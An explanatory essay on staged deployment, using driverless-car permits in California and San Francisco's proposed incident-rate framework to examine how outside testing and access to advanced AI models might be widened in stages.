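# Staged deployment and staged access for advanced AI under external testing

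## What does it mean to widen a system's use in stages?

Staged deployment means putting a new technology into use a little at a time, and using its record so far to decide how much further it may go. Road authorities do this when they permit a few driverless cars in part of a city before considering the rest. Other regulators supervise time-limited trials of new products. Software companies do it with updates and call it canarying, after the canaries that once warned miners of gas. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines the term as a partial and time-limited deployment of a change, together with an evaluation of it. Companies that build the most capable AI models now give some of them to a few chosen users first. Some also let outside organisations test a model before its public release, which is called external testing.

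A familiar technology does not need to be introduced in stages. A new bridge of a known design, for example, can simply open. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015) calls a technology "experimental" when there is too little operating experience to judge its risks from the past. Laboratory tests help, but much of the uncertainty goes away only once people use the technology. Van de Poel starts from David Collingridge's dilemma: while a technology is young and easy to change, its social effects are unclear, and by the time they are clear, it has often become too entrenched to change. He prefers gradual introduction to trying harder at prediction, and he lists sixteen conditions for doing it acceptably. Several of them describe how to run a staged scheme. They include exhausting the other reasonable ways of learning about the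 risks, monitoring what happens, being able and willing to adapt or stop, containing the risks as far as is reasonable, and scaling up deliberately, both to avoid large-scale harm and to learn more along the way.

### Stages and gates

Suppose a town council lets a company run ten driverless shuttles. Until the shuttles have covered a combined 200,000 miles, they may carry passengers only in daylight and dry weather, on the streets around the station, at up to 25 miles an hour. A *stage* is a period of use under stated limits like these. The limits may be tighter than the shuttle's *operational design domain*, which is the range of road, speed, weather and time-of-day conditions its maker designed it for. For example, the council may want to see the shuttles run in dry weather first, even if the maker is confident they can handle rain.

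The miles are the *exposure*, the amount of use in which harm could occur. The council also has to write down what counts as an *incident*, an event that a stated rule treats as harm or as a warning of harm. If the rule counts only injuries in collisions, it excludes a passenger who hits her head when the shuttle brakes hard without colliding with anything. The council should decide in advance whether to count such injuries.

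By the end of the stage, the shuttles have driven 200,000 miles and injured one cyclist. The *incident rate* is the number of incidents divided by a measure of exposure, called the *denominator*, which here is miles. The shuttles' rate is therefore 500 injuries per 100 million miles. The *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025), from the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), proposes licensing autonomous vehicles (AVs) step by step. Its placeholder standard is the 2022 American average for human drivers, which was 75 per 100 million miles. The shuttles appear nearly seven times worse than human drivers, but without that one injury their rate would have been zero.

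A *gate* is the condition that the company must meet before it moves to a wider stage. An obvious one is an injury rate no worse than the human rate. Over 200,000 miles, though, the company can meet that condition only by having no injuries at all, because a single injury puts its rate at 500 per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate. The council may think it has set a statistical standard when one injury is enough to decide the result.

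At the gate the council can widen the service to fifty shuttles and evening hours, hold it where it is, or cut it back. Cutting back is the hardest, because by then passengers rely on the shuttle and a company has paid for the vehicles. It helps to have a *stopping rule*, in which the council decides in advance which results will halt the trial, such as one death or two injuries in a month, so that nobody has to argue about what should halt it after an incident. SFCTA's proposal leaves more room for judgement. The regulator considers how severe an incident was and whether a reasonable human driver could have avoided it, and must then justify and document its decision either way.

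Injuries are so rare that a council tracking only injuries will have little data to go on. SFCTA therefore pairs lagging metrics, which count actual harm, with leading ones. A *leading indicator* is a frequent, minor event that serves as early warning of rarer and worse ones, such as a shuttle sitting in a traffic lane for more than two minutes. The shuttles might do that sixty times in a stage, which is enough to show a trend. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) argue similarly that if near misses greatly outnumber real losses, a developer who tracks down their causes can gain confidence faster than the losses accumulate. A leading indicator is useful only if the minor event tends to occur alongside the serious one. A shuttle that stops at every doubtful shadow will make many unplanned stops and annoy the drivers behind it, but will perhaps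 hit fewer people.

The first shuttle had no record, so before letting it out the council needed a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA, in its *MIRA AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023), recommends that developers submit one to the regulator, because the technology is changing too fast, and agreed methods are too scarce, for a fixed list of requirements. The evidence covers the vehicle, where it will operate, the safety analysis, the testing, and the company's safety management. The argument must explain why all of that together is enough. Even a small pilot needs a safety case because, as Koopman and Wagner point out, somebody still has to decide that the vehicle will probably be safe enough at that scale.

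### Limiting harm and proving safety

The automation and road safety experts who advised SFCTA on its proposal distinguished two aims a staged scheme can have. *Risk management* means limiting the public's exposure to danger from the vehicles. *Proof of safety* means showing with statistical rigour what the safety outcomes are. SFCTA says its scheme is mainly for risk management, but that the data it collects could support proof of safety in the long term.

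The shuttles show how different these aims can be. The expected number of injuries is the number of miles driven multiplied by the true injury rate per mile. Suppose the shuttles are four times as dangerous as human drivers, at 300 injuries per 100 million miles. They would then cause an average of 0.6 injuries over 200,000 miles and 60 over 20 million. The council does not know the true rate, but it can manage the risk from the first day by limiting the miles, which keeps the expected harm small even if the shuttles turn out to be dangerous.

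A clean record leaves the council almost as ignorant as before. If injuries occur independently and at a steady rate, shuttles four times as dangerous as human drivers still have about a 55% chance of finishing the stage without hurting anyone, compared with about 86% for shuttles as safe as human drivers. The council should expect a clean record in both cases, so the record gives it little help in telling them apart, even if the stage has fully served its protective purpose.

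Koopman and Wagner argue that only deployment at scale can resolve the uncertainty about a self-driving car's safety, but that this uncertainty prevents anyone from justifying such deployment with high confidence. They propose requiring less confidence from the developer on the first day and more work afterward. The developer does as much testing and sound engineering as is practicable, reaches a reasonable expectation of safety, and then monitors operations closely enough to catch mistakes before multiple fatal crashes accumulate. Their warning that a developer must not aim low at the start on the grounds that later updates will fix the bugs applies to any staged scheme.

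This approach is defensible, but people can easily misread its results. Passing three gates sounds like three proofs of safety. Under risk management, it may only mean that nothing bad enough to stop the scheme has happened yet, in conditions that the regulator picked because they were easy.

Capping exposure limits harm only if one unit of exposure cannot do unlimited damage. Driving meets this condition, since a shuttle at 25 miles an hour can kill someone but cannot kill a thousand people in an afternoon. SFCTA's proposal restricts speed, area, hours, road type and weather as well as the number of vehicles, so it limits both the severity of a typical crash and the likely number of crashes. But a single run of software that can copy files, send messages or run commands on other people's machines may do a great deal of harm, so a cap on runs is much weaker protection than a cap on miles.

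### Three limits that AI writing runs together

Discussions of advanced AI use terms like "limited access" for largely unrelated restrictions, at least three of which need separate names.

| Limit | What it restricts | Narrow setting | Wide setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Who may use the model | A few chosen organisations | The general public |
| Tester access | What an outside tester may see and use | The public product | Versions without safeguards, the model's internals, company records |
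| Environment reach | What the system under test can affect | A closed simulation | The live internet |

*Staged release* is the approach most similar to the shuttle scheme. The company starts with few users because having more creates more chances for harm.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides *tester access* into access to the model, information about the model, and time. Access to the model has three levels. With black-box access, the tester sends in questions and reads the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access gives the tester full access to the internals and lets them retrain the model. Information can include details of the training data, the company's own test results and its safeguards.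 Time ranges from no access before release to more than twenty business days. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, the outside testers Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week.

The argument for more of all three is that testers with too little will miss dangerous capabilities. Someone who can test only the public product is testing its filters as much as the model, and limits on how many questions they may send can leave them with too few results for a statistically meaningful finding. Widening a tester's access therefore adds evidence without the added exposure of a wider release, though it carries some risk of its own. Charnock and colleagues mention leaks of company secrets and, in the extreme case, a malicious tester getting help with a cyberattack from a version of the model that never refuses requests. They think companies can probably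 manage these risks with measures from other industries, such as temporary accounts, audit trails and non-disclosure agreements.

*Environment reach* is how far a system can affect its surroundings, regardless of who is using it. It matters most for agents, AI systems that take actions as well as answer questions. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) distinguishes simulated environments, which have fixed boundaries and which the operator can often reset; mediated environments, where the system affects the world only through people who act on its output; and physical environments, where the system moves real objects and the consequences may be permanent. The live internet doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. An agent that changes a file on a stranger's server moves no physical object, but it acts without a person in between, and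 no one can count on resetting the server afterwards. For testing, an open network connection therefore belongs well towards the dangerous end of the range.

A company can change each limit without changing the others. It can give one laboratory everything it has on a model while keeping the model inside a closed simulation. It can also withhold a model from the public, show testers very little of it, and run it on a machine with a working internet connection. By the standards of staged release, this would count as extremely cautious because the model has no users, but the model could still reach a hospital's website. This issue seldom arises with cars, because a shuttle on a public street can affect what happens there regardless of who is riding in it.

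### Two meanings of "sandbox"

The word "sandbox" makes the confusion worse. In computing, it means a confined place to run an untrusted program. The glossary entry *Sandbox* from NIST, the US standards institute, describes a highly controlled environment in which an application has only the permissions it strictly needs and usually cannot access the file system or the network. Even in computing the term is imprecise. According to *A systematic analysis of the science of sandboxing*, programmers who try to define it often list products instead.

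In regulation, a sandbox is a supervised trial. Merriam-Webster defines it as a controlled environment under a regulatory authority where existing rules are relaxed or removed so that businesses can experiment more freely with new products. A business in a regulatory sandbox often has more freedom than usual and may be serving real customers, whereas a computing sandbox restricts a program so that it should affect nobody outside. "We tested it in a sandbox" can therefore mean either that the system could not have hurt anyone or that the public was already using it. From here on, "sandbox" means the regulatory scheme, and "isolated test environment" means the computing kind.

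### What takes the place of miles?

The shuttle example relied on counting miles, which are an imperfect unit. Koopman and Wagner warn that a company can accumulate easy miles, or change the software partway through testing so that the earlier miles were in effect driven by a different vehicle. Still, driving is one bounded task, and miles are similar enough that adding them up makes sense.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate a Waymo driverless car and a general-purpose AI system on the same scales. The AI system is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, a 2024 model that newer ones have long since overtaken. The car scores higher on autonomy and on its power to affect its surroundings, and the two score the same on the complexity of their goals. Claude scores higher only on generality, by one step on a scale from zero to five. But that step runs from mastery of closely related tasks with a common structure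 to competence across quite different kinds of task, and the council could add up the car's miles because its tasks had that common structure. An AI agent may summarise a contract and then probe a computer network for weaknesses. Anyone measuring its exposure could count tasks, hours, users or individual actions. Each choice would give a different incident rate, and there is no agreement on which is right. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also note that new tools or a new setting can change what the same underlying model is able to do, and they ask at what point it becomes a different agent. If it has become one, it is unclear how much of the record from an earlier stage still applies.

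A company can disconnect a test machine from the internet, or limit a model to five testers, without a common unit for measuring incident rates. Relaxing those limits is harder, because whoever proposes ten testers or an open connection has to say what in the record so far justifies it. A car has a bounded task, and its incidents can be counted per mile. What comparable measure is there for a general-purpose agent, and is it enough to decide when outside testing may widen?

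## How do road permits for driverless cars expand and shrink?

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) calls the state's rules for autonomous vehicles the most comprehensive in the country. The DMV decides whether a car may drive itself on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates for-hire transport, decides whether the company may carry passengers in that car and charge them. Much as with the council's ten shuttles, each permit covers stated roads, speeds, hours and weather, and a company can apply for more as it gains experience. But neither agency has set a maximum rate of injuries per mile. A company gets broader permission by driving enough miles and filing documents that satisfy an official, and its incidents matter mainly when the DMV wants to restrict or revoke that permission.

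### Seven permits from two agencies

The DMV issues three permits. The first allows testing with a safety driver, a trained person who sits in the driver's seat and can take over at any moment. The second allows testing with nobody in that seat. Under both, members of the public may ride but the company can't charge them. The third, the deployment permit, lets the company sell rides or vehicles. In June 2026, 36 companies held the first permit and six had received the second, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing. Only a handful of companies have ever received the third.

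Until April 2026, the California DMV did not require a company to drive any set distance before moving from one permit to the next. The rules it adopted on 28 April require 50,000 test miles at each phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, according to its announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

| DMV permit | What it allows | Miles first, light vehicle | Miles first, heavy vehicle |
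|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | Tests without fares, trained driver in the seat | None on public roads | None on public roads |
| Driverless testing | Tests without fares, empty driver's seat | 50,000 with a safety driver | 500,000 with a safety driver |
| Driverless deployment | Commercial service, sale or lease | 50,000 more without a driver | 500,000 more without a driver |

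"Heavy" means over 10,000 pounds, which includes the freight trucks that California previously barred from driving themselves on its roads. A truck may complete up to 400,000 of its miles in each phase in other states. The law firm Covington puts the totals before driverless deployment at 100,000 miles for a light vehicle and a million for a heavy one. Slow vehicles need fewer miles. If the council's shuttles could not physically exceed 25 miles an hour, 10,000 miles per phase would be enough.

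The CPUC has its own four levels for companies that carry passengers. At the first two, rides are free, with a safety driver at the first and without one at the second. At the third, the company may charge fares but must keep the safety driver, and at the fourth it may charge fares without one. When SFCTA reviewed the commission's rules in 2025, it found broad goals, such as protecting passengers, but no performance targets, because the commission had declined to set any. The DMV's new rules do not change the CPUC's requirements.

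### Who draws the limits

A permit covers the vehicle's operational design domain, which the company defines in its application. The company also lists common conditions the vehicle cannot handle, such as fog, black ice or construction zones, and certifies that the vehicle cannot drive itself in areas outside the domain. If the vehicle operates outside the domain anyway, the DMV may revoke the permit.

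So the limits mostly reflect what the manufacturer thinks its vehicle can do. The council was stricter and allowed its shuttles to run only in dry weather. California imposes such limits only in some cases. For example, it bars heavy trucks from local roads with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour or less unless the road is on a direct route between depots, fuel stations or similar sites.

To widen the scope, a company with a deployment permit has to apply for an amended one. The final text, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, lists seven changes that need approval first:

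- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a top speed more than 15 miles an hour higher
- a new area
- the removal of a restricted condition, such as fog
- a new make or model of vehicle
- different days or hours

Each application needs an updated safety case and at least 25,000 test miles for a light vehicle, or 250,000 for a heavy one, driven throughout the domain where the company wants to operate. A company with a permit for speeds up to 35 miles an hour can go up to 50 without asking for permission, but must ask before going faster.

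Fleet size isn't on the list, which is an odd omission for a staged scheme. A company could go from fifty cars to a thousand on the same streets at the same hours without triggering the requirement, though its exposure would grow about twentyfold. The closest thing to a check is an item in the safety case, where the company may mention how large a fleet it expects to run.

New driving software isn't on the list either. The DMV expects companies to update their software regularly, and requiring 25,000 new miles for every patch would be hard. But if updates don't require new miles, Koopman and Wagner's objection to changing the software partway through applies in full.

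A testing permit lasts two years. A deployment permit lasts until the DMV suspends or revokes it or the company gives it up, so a company that has reached this final stage faces no scheduled review.

### What satisfies the department

The mileage requirement shows that a company has some experience on the relevant roads, much like a learner driver's logbook, but it isn't a safety test. At the average rate for human drivers, a company would expect about 0.04 injuries in 50,000 miles, or one injury for every 27 companies that drive that far. The requirement also doesn't depend on whether anyone got hurt.

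The company also submits its mileage and its record for the past year, including the crashes it reported to federal regulators, its hard-braking events, and the occasions when a driverless vehicle got stuck. Officials could calculate rates from these figures, but the DMV has set no figure to compare them with.

The 2026 rules also make a safety case mandatory. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* lists fourteen elements it should cover, from the design of the system to what the company does after a crash. Covington points out that federal regulators have for years only encouraged voluntary self-assessments, which tend to be high-level narratives that nobody approves. California's version is considerably tougher, and the department may bring in outside experts to review it. But the company only has to file a "comprehensive description" of the safety case and a description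 of the evidence, so the department may never see much of the underlying data unless it asks.

Finally, the company's testing must satisfy the department that the system does not pose an "unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". The previous standard was whether the vehicles were "safe to operate on public roads". Neither version sets a numerical threshold, and as Covington notes, the new one does not define "unreasonable risk". The safety case does not clarify the standard, because the DMV defines a safety case as an argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

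Leaving the standard vague is defensible. With so few miles on record, a numerical injury standard would mostly measure luck, as it did for the shuttles, and an official who reads the engineering evidence may do better. But nobody outside the department can tell in advance what will pass, or check afterwards whether it treated two companies with similar records the same way.

### What the DMV now counts

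Before April 2026, California required companies to report their mileage and crashes to the DMV during testing, but not at the widest stage, once they held a deployment permit. SFCTA notes that reported autonomous test mileage in the state fell from 9.1 million in 2023 to 4.5 million in 2024, probably because Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had moved more of its driving from testing to deployment.

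The main national crash record has a similar gap. A standing order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, requires companies to report crashes on public roads if the automated system was driving at the time or shortly before. The State Assembly's paper counts 218 crashes with injuries since 2021, seven of them serious, and two deaths. NHTSA doesn't ask for mileage, so nobody can calculate rates per mile from the federal data alone.

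California now requires every company with a deployment permit to report its autonomous miles each quarter, along with its crashes in the federal format. The DMV wrote the June 2025 version of the federal crash-reporting order into its own rules, so the crash reports will continue even if NHTSA drops the order. Having both mileage and crash reports is an improvement because they can be used to calculate an incident rate for the state's deployed fleets, whether or not the DMV ever uses one.

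The DMV also replaced its "disengagement" reports, which recorded occasions when the automated system switched off because of a failure or a safety concern. Companies now report more specific events. One is an immobilisation, in which a driverless vehicle stops in an active traffic lane, cannot continue, and needs somebody to retrieve it or drive it away. Another is hard braking, which means slowing by at least 3 metres per second, at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles an hour or higher.

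Immobilisations and hard braking are both plausible leading indicators, but their definitions leave a lot out. During a blackout in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call stayed on hold for 53 minutes. Many of the blackout stops might never have appeared in a report, because a car that blocks a lane for ten minutes and then drives off by itself is not an immobilisation under the new definition. The braking definition excludes streets with a 25 mile-an-hour limit, where pedestrians are common. Companies report hard braking only while testing or when applying for deployment, so the reports stop just as exposure starts to grow.

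### How a permit shrinks

For years the DMV could formally respond to a problem only by suspending or revoking a permit, and by the State Assembly's count it had acted against just two companies by June 2026. The first was Pony.ai, which swiftly lost its permit after one of its test cars hit a centre divider and a traffic sign in October 2021. NHTSA traced the crash to a tiny rounding discrepancy, which a diagnostic check could mistake for an error in the car's location and shut off the driving system. The car crashed within 2.5 seconds of the shutdown. Pony.ai corrected the code, NHTSA accepted the fix, and the DMV restored the permit by late 2022 on condition that a safety driver was on board.

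That decision did not depend on an incident rate, and there seems to be little reason it should have. A human driver's crash is little evidence about other drivers, but if a software fault causes a crash, every car with the same software may have that fault, so a single incident can justify taking the whole fleet off the road. This also helps explain California's lopsided use of evidence, since one revealing crash is much more informative than a short clean record.

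The 2026 rules give the DMV less drastic options. It can order a company to run fewer vehicles in an area, shrink the operational design domain, shorten the hours, limit the speed or weather conditions in which the vehicles operate, or put a person back in the vehicle. The DMV normally gives 30 days' notice before restricting a deployment permit, but it can act immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard". Unlike "unreasonable risk", this term has a definition: a substantial likelihood that someone will suffer a severe injury, or that a severe injury will get worse, before the DMV can finish investigating. The DMV lifts a restriction if it is satisfied with the company's data on how it fixed the problem.

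Emergency officials can shrink a company's driving area even faster. They can send the company a message marking out an area, such as the streets around a fire, and the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it.

### The Cruise case

The DMV lacked those smaller tools when it regulated Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. In August 2023 the CPUC authorised Cruise and Waymo to run paid driverless services across San Francisco around the clock. The city attorney's office asked the commission to reconsider because it had not first required either company to meet specific safety requirements.

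Within days of the approval, Cruise cars had blocked emergency responders, frozen at intersections and been in a collision with a fire engine. The DMV persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet, to no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night. The night cap is presumably higher because fewer people are on the streets. Suspending the permit would have ended the service. The cut instead moved deployment back a stage, though it required Cruise's consent.

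On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian at Fifth and Market streets and fled. The impact threw the pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped after the collision, but then tried to pull over and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet. A smaller fleet makes an encounter like this less likely on any given day, but it doesn't change how the car behaves after a collision.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits, effective immediately. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four grounds: Cruise's vehicles were not safe for public operation, the company had misrepresented safety information, its conduct made the testing an unreasonable risk to the public, and public safety required an immediate suspension. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so it went from the DMV's widest stage to its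 narrowest in a day. The CPUC then suspended Cruise's permission to carry passengers.

In its suspension order, obtained by the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, the DMV wrote that Cruise "failed to disclose that the AV executed a pullover maneuver". According to the State Assembly, the complaint was that Cruise had paused its video of the crash before the part that showed the dragging. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a human driver, and General Motors later stopped funding it.

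The DMV cited both the cars' performance and the company's conduct, so it's unclear whether either alone would have been enough. But the case shows that a company can lose nearly everything over one incident if the regulator stops trusting its account.

### Records that only the company holds

An incident rate would not have exposed the problem in California in 2023. Everyone knew that a Cruise car had been in a collision and that someone was seriously hurt. The alleged omission concerned what the car did next, so a register of injury crashes would have had one entry with or without the missing part of the video. The omission matters once a regulator tries to judge the incident itself, as SFCTA proposes, and the best evidence for that judgement belongs to the company with the most to lose from it.

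The 2026 rules only partly deal with this. Each vehicle must save its sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, in a form the company cannot edit, and the company must keep the data for three years. In the Cruise case the important part came after the collision, so a recorder that met this minimum could have missed it. The DMV can ask for more footage, but its staff have to know that more exists.

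Minor events are harder still to check. A serious crash on Market Street brings witnesses, police and a federal investigation, but a car that stalls on an empty street at 3 a.m. may go unseen. San Francisco officials warned in 2023 that, for this reason, the incidents the public reported were probably a fraction of the total. According to the State Assembly's paper, the DMV had learned of immobilisations only from social media and news reports. A regulator therefore depends most on the company for information about the events it would most like to use as early warnings.

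Police officers could give the DMV a source of information independent of the companies. Since 1 July 2026, they have been able to issue a notice when a driverless vehicle appears to break a traffic law. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the vehicle or hands it to the company's representative, and the company has 72 hours to send it to the DMV. The officer must send the DMV a copy directly only when issuing a notice without stopping the vehicle. It would be simple to require officers to send a copy every time, and the DMV could then check the company's reports against the officers' notices.

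Outsiders can check even less. The CPUC has required more detailed reports on mileage, collisions and stoppages since January 2025, but SFCTA found the first ones heavily redacted. Companies had asked for confidential treatment, and the commission's website listed some requests as "under review" more than three years later.

The DMV's main defence against companies misrepresenting safety information is the threat of immediate permit suspension, which it can impose even if nobody was hurt. The rule is sensible because it can make concealing an incident do a company more harm than the incident itself, but it deters a company only to the extent that the company expects to get caught.

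### The rules in court

The new rules may be changed or overturned. The Teamsters union sued several state agencies on 5 August 2026 (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*). Its complaint is mainly about trucks and jobs. The union alleges that the DMV avoided a required economic study by using a process meant for changes with less than $50 million in costs or benefits in the first year, and that the DMV claimed driverless trucks would eliminate no jobs (Teamsters, 2026).

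The union's request could affect much more than trucks. According to Missoula Current, the union wants a judge in Alameda County to set aside the amended regulations and stop the DMV from enforcing them. If a court set aside the whole package, robotaxi companies would no longer face mileage gates, and the DMV would lose its new powers to restrict those companies. Covington also says that some design requirements, such as the two-way voice link for emergency crews, may conflict with federal authority over vehicle standards.

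### Lighter and different schemes

Most American states require less than California. The trade site Carrier Atlas describes California's approach as more prescriptive than those of at least 26 other states, and many California companies had to test their heavy trucks in states like Texas because they had no clear legal route at home. Texas long required no state permit for driverless vehicles. Under a law it passed in 2025, companies need state authorisation for driverless commercial service, but they get it largely by declaring that they meet the conditions. A state that skips California's mileage requirement loses very little evidence about injuries. It loses more evidence if it also does not collect regular reports of mileage and stalled vehicles.

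Singapore's Land Transport Authority tests how vehicles drive, so it has some evidence that it gathered itself. A vehicle must pass an assessment on a closed circuit before it can begin trials on public roads with a safety operator on board, and it faces further assessments before wider trials. A closed-circuit test can show that a car handles junctions badly, but it is unlikely to produce anything like the sequence of events on Market Street.

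Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to set safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act doesn't specify an injury rate, so officials still have to decide what record would show that a car meets that standard. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to give false safety information or withhold it, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured. When the operator holds the data, the threat of prosecution is a stronger deterrent against hiding or falsifying it than the loss of a permit.

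## What would a permit scheme based on incident rates look like?

California asks companies for mileage and crash reports but has never set a maximum rate of harm. SFCTA proposed limits in September 2025. Under its proposal, a driverless taxi service would expand in five stages. To reach each stage, a company would have to drive a minimum distance while keeping its rates of crashes, stalled cars and obstructed emergency crews below the limits. The agency's board approved the proposal 9-0 but can't implement it, because only the state can license the cars. According to SFCTA's *Resolution Approving the Conceptual Safety-Focused Autonomous Vehicle Permitting Framework* (2025), state regulators had not adopted the city's earlier calls for performance standards and incremental deployment.

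### Five stages

| Stage | Cars per 250,000 residents | Hours | Area | Top speed | Miles needed to enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | 100 | All | Few or no limits | 65 mph | None |
| Driverless pilot, no fares | 50 | Evening | Mainly low-density residential | 25 mph | 2 million with a safety driver |
| Driverless commercial 1 | 100 | Evening | Mainly low-density residential | 25 mph | 1 million driverless |
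| Driverless commercial 2 | 500 | Midday and evening | All but the urban core | 35 mph | 2 million driverless |
| Driverless commercial 3 | 1,000 | All | Few or no limits | 65 mph | 5 million driverless |

The driverless mileages are cumulative, so a company that enters the second commercial stage with two million miles needs three million more for the third. In San Francisco, the fleet limits would allow about 170 cars in the pilot and 3,400 in the last stage. California's own rules have no such cap and require 50,000 supervised miles for a light vehicle, compared with two million under this scheme.

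In the first stage, cars with a safety driver may use freeways at any hour and in any weather, which driverless cars may not do until the last stage. The rules are looser at first because the safety driver is the main protection. Once there is no safety driver, limits on speed, hours and place provide that protection instead. SFCTA expects supervised cars to have a lower incident rate than ordinary drivers and treats a higher one as a warning sign.

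### Crashes per mile, blockages per day

The crash limits are 132 property-damage collisions, 75 injuries and 1.33 deaths per 100 million miles. They are the same at every stage, because SFCTA thinks it is never acceptable for the cars to have a worse safety record than human drivers. The limits on other events get much stricter as the service grows:

| Events per 100 million miles | Pilot | Commercial 1 | Commercial 2 | Commercial 3 |
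|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned stops over 2 minutes | 500,000 | 167,000 | 25,000 | 12,500 |
| Unplanned stops over 15 minutes | 50,000 | 17,000 | 2,500 | 1,300 |
| Obstructions of emergency crews | 7,000 | 3,000 | 400 | 200 |
| Vehicles that someone has to retrieve | 7,000 | 3,000 | 400 | 200 |

SFCTA's stated reason is that the cars move into more complex surroundings and in larger numbers. Its notes on the limits show that each row works out to a roughly constant number of events in the city, such as ten stops of over two minutes a day, or one obstructed emergency crew a week. Ten stops a day is a rate of 500,000 per 100 million miles for a fleet that drives 2,000 miles a day, but 12,500 for one that drives 80,000. Fire crews are affected by how often cars block them each week, regardless of how far the fleet drives.

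The crash limits, by contrast, are based on a human driver's record over the same distance, so they allow more injuries as the fleet drives more. A company whose cars drive four million miles a month would be exactly at the limit if they injured three people a month.

SFCTA suggests that local rates, or rates for alert and attentive drivers, might be better than these placeholders. The placeholders come from NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2022* (2024), which counts property-damage crashes only if the police recorded them, whereas the San Francisco scheme would count any collision that damages property. The national rate also counts a collision between two cars once but includes both cars' miles, while a driverless fleet would have to count the same collision against its own miles alone. So a fleet that drove exactly like the average American would probably exceed the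 limit. The death limit, by contrast, is too high. SFCTA labels 1.33 as excluding alcohol-impaired drivers, but in NHTSA's figures it covers all deaths, and removing those from drunk driving would leave about 0.91.

At the mileages set for the gates, the crash limits allow only a few events. A company with one million driverless miles is allowed at most one property-damage collision and no injuries. With five million miles, it is allowed at most six collisions and three injuries. A single death puts any company with less than about 75 million miles over the limit, so in practice every gate requires zero deaths.

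### A simulated company

SFCTA lacked the real data it needed to demonstrate the scheme. California's mileage and crash data were incomplete and fragmented, and before 2025 no state regulator collected data on incidents short of a crash, apart from disengagements. The agency therefore invented a company, Omicron, and generated all the data used below by simulating its cars day by day, drawing each car's mileage and incidents at random. It took the crash rates from national figures for human drivers, and the rates of unplanned stops from local records, news reports and social media.

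Omicron began testing in January 2022 and drove 2.6 million miles with safety drivers without a collision. It had 1,501 disengagements, about a ninth of what the limit allowed. The California DMV has since stopped collecting disengagement counts. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) says they gave no meaningful insight into safety because companies had to report precautionary and routine takeovers along with real failures.

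The driverless pilot began in October 2023, and the first collision came a month later. Omicron had driven about 309,000 driverless miles by the end of the quarter, so one collision gave it a rate of 324 collisions per 100 million miles, well over the limit of 132. The regulator put Omicron on provisional status, which required it to report a lower rate every quarter until it was back under the limit. Its rate fell back under the limit in May 2024.

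The cars did not have to improve for that to happen. A company with one collision falls below a rate of 132 once it has driven about 758,000 miles, so Omicron could leave provisional status by driving further without another collision. The scheme therefore encourages a company with a bad rate to drive more, which is awkward when its cars may really be dangerous.

The text of SFCTA's report at one point mistakenly calls this first collision an injury, while its table shows property damage and no injuries. The category matters because Omicron finished the pilot with about 1.3 million driverless miles and that one collision, a rate of 77, which is below the property-damage limit of 132 but above the injury limit of 75.

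Omicron then spent only three months in the first commercial stage, where it drove about 745,000 miles and had one more property-damage collision and its first injury. Counting that stage alone, its property-damage and injury rates were both 134, which is over both limits. Omicron advanced because SFCTA counts from the first driverless mile. Running totals make the rates steadier, but they also let a company carry easy miles forward. Omicron's pilot miles, driven on quiet streets in the evening at up to 25 miles an hour, helped it qualify for busier streets at 35.

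In the second commercial stage, a cluster of collisions pushed Omicron over the property-damage and injury limits, but both rates fell back below the limits within the year. Omicron could have moved to the final stage in October 2025 if its cars had stopped less often. They made about 15,500 stops of over two minutes per 100 million miles, which was well below the previous gate's limit of 25,000 but above the next gate's limit of 12,500. Omicron took until April 2027 to get below that limit.

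So unplanned stops held Omicron back for eighteen months while its crash record was good enough to advance. There is a case for this, because a blocked lane is a nuisance even if nobody gets hurt, and because Omicron had 2,396 stops but only ten injuries by the end of the stage, so its stop rate was measured much more precisely than its injury rate. But a company under this pressure may make its cars less likely to stop, and the regulator would then have to watch for extra collisions, which are rarer and so take longer to detect.

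By the end of 2032, Omicron had driven 220 million driverless miles, with 257 property-damage collisions, 140 injuries and no deaths. Its stop rate was well under the limit, but its nearly 3,000 cars were making around 400 long stops a month. That is about thirteen a day, more than the ten a day on which the limit was based.

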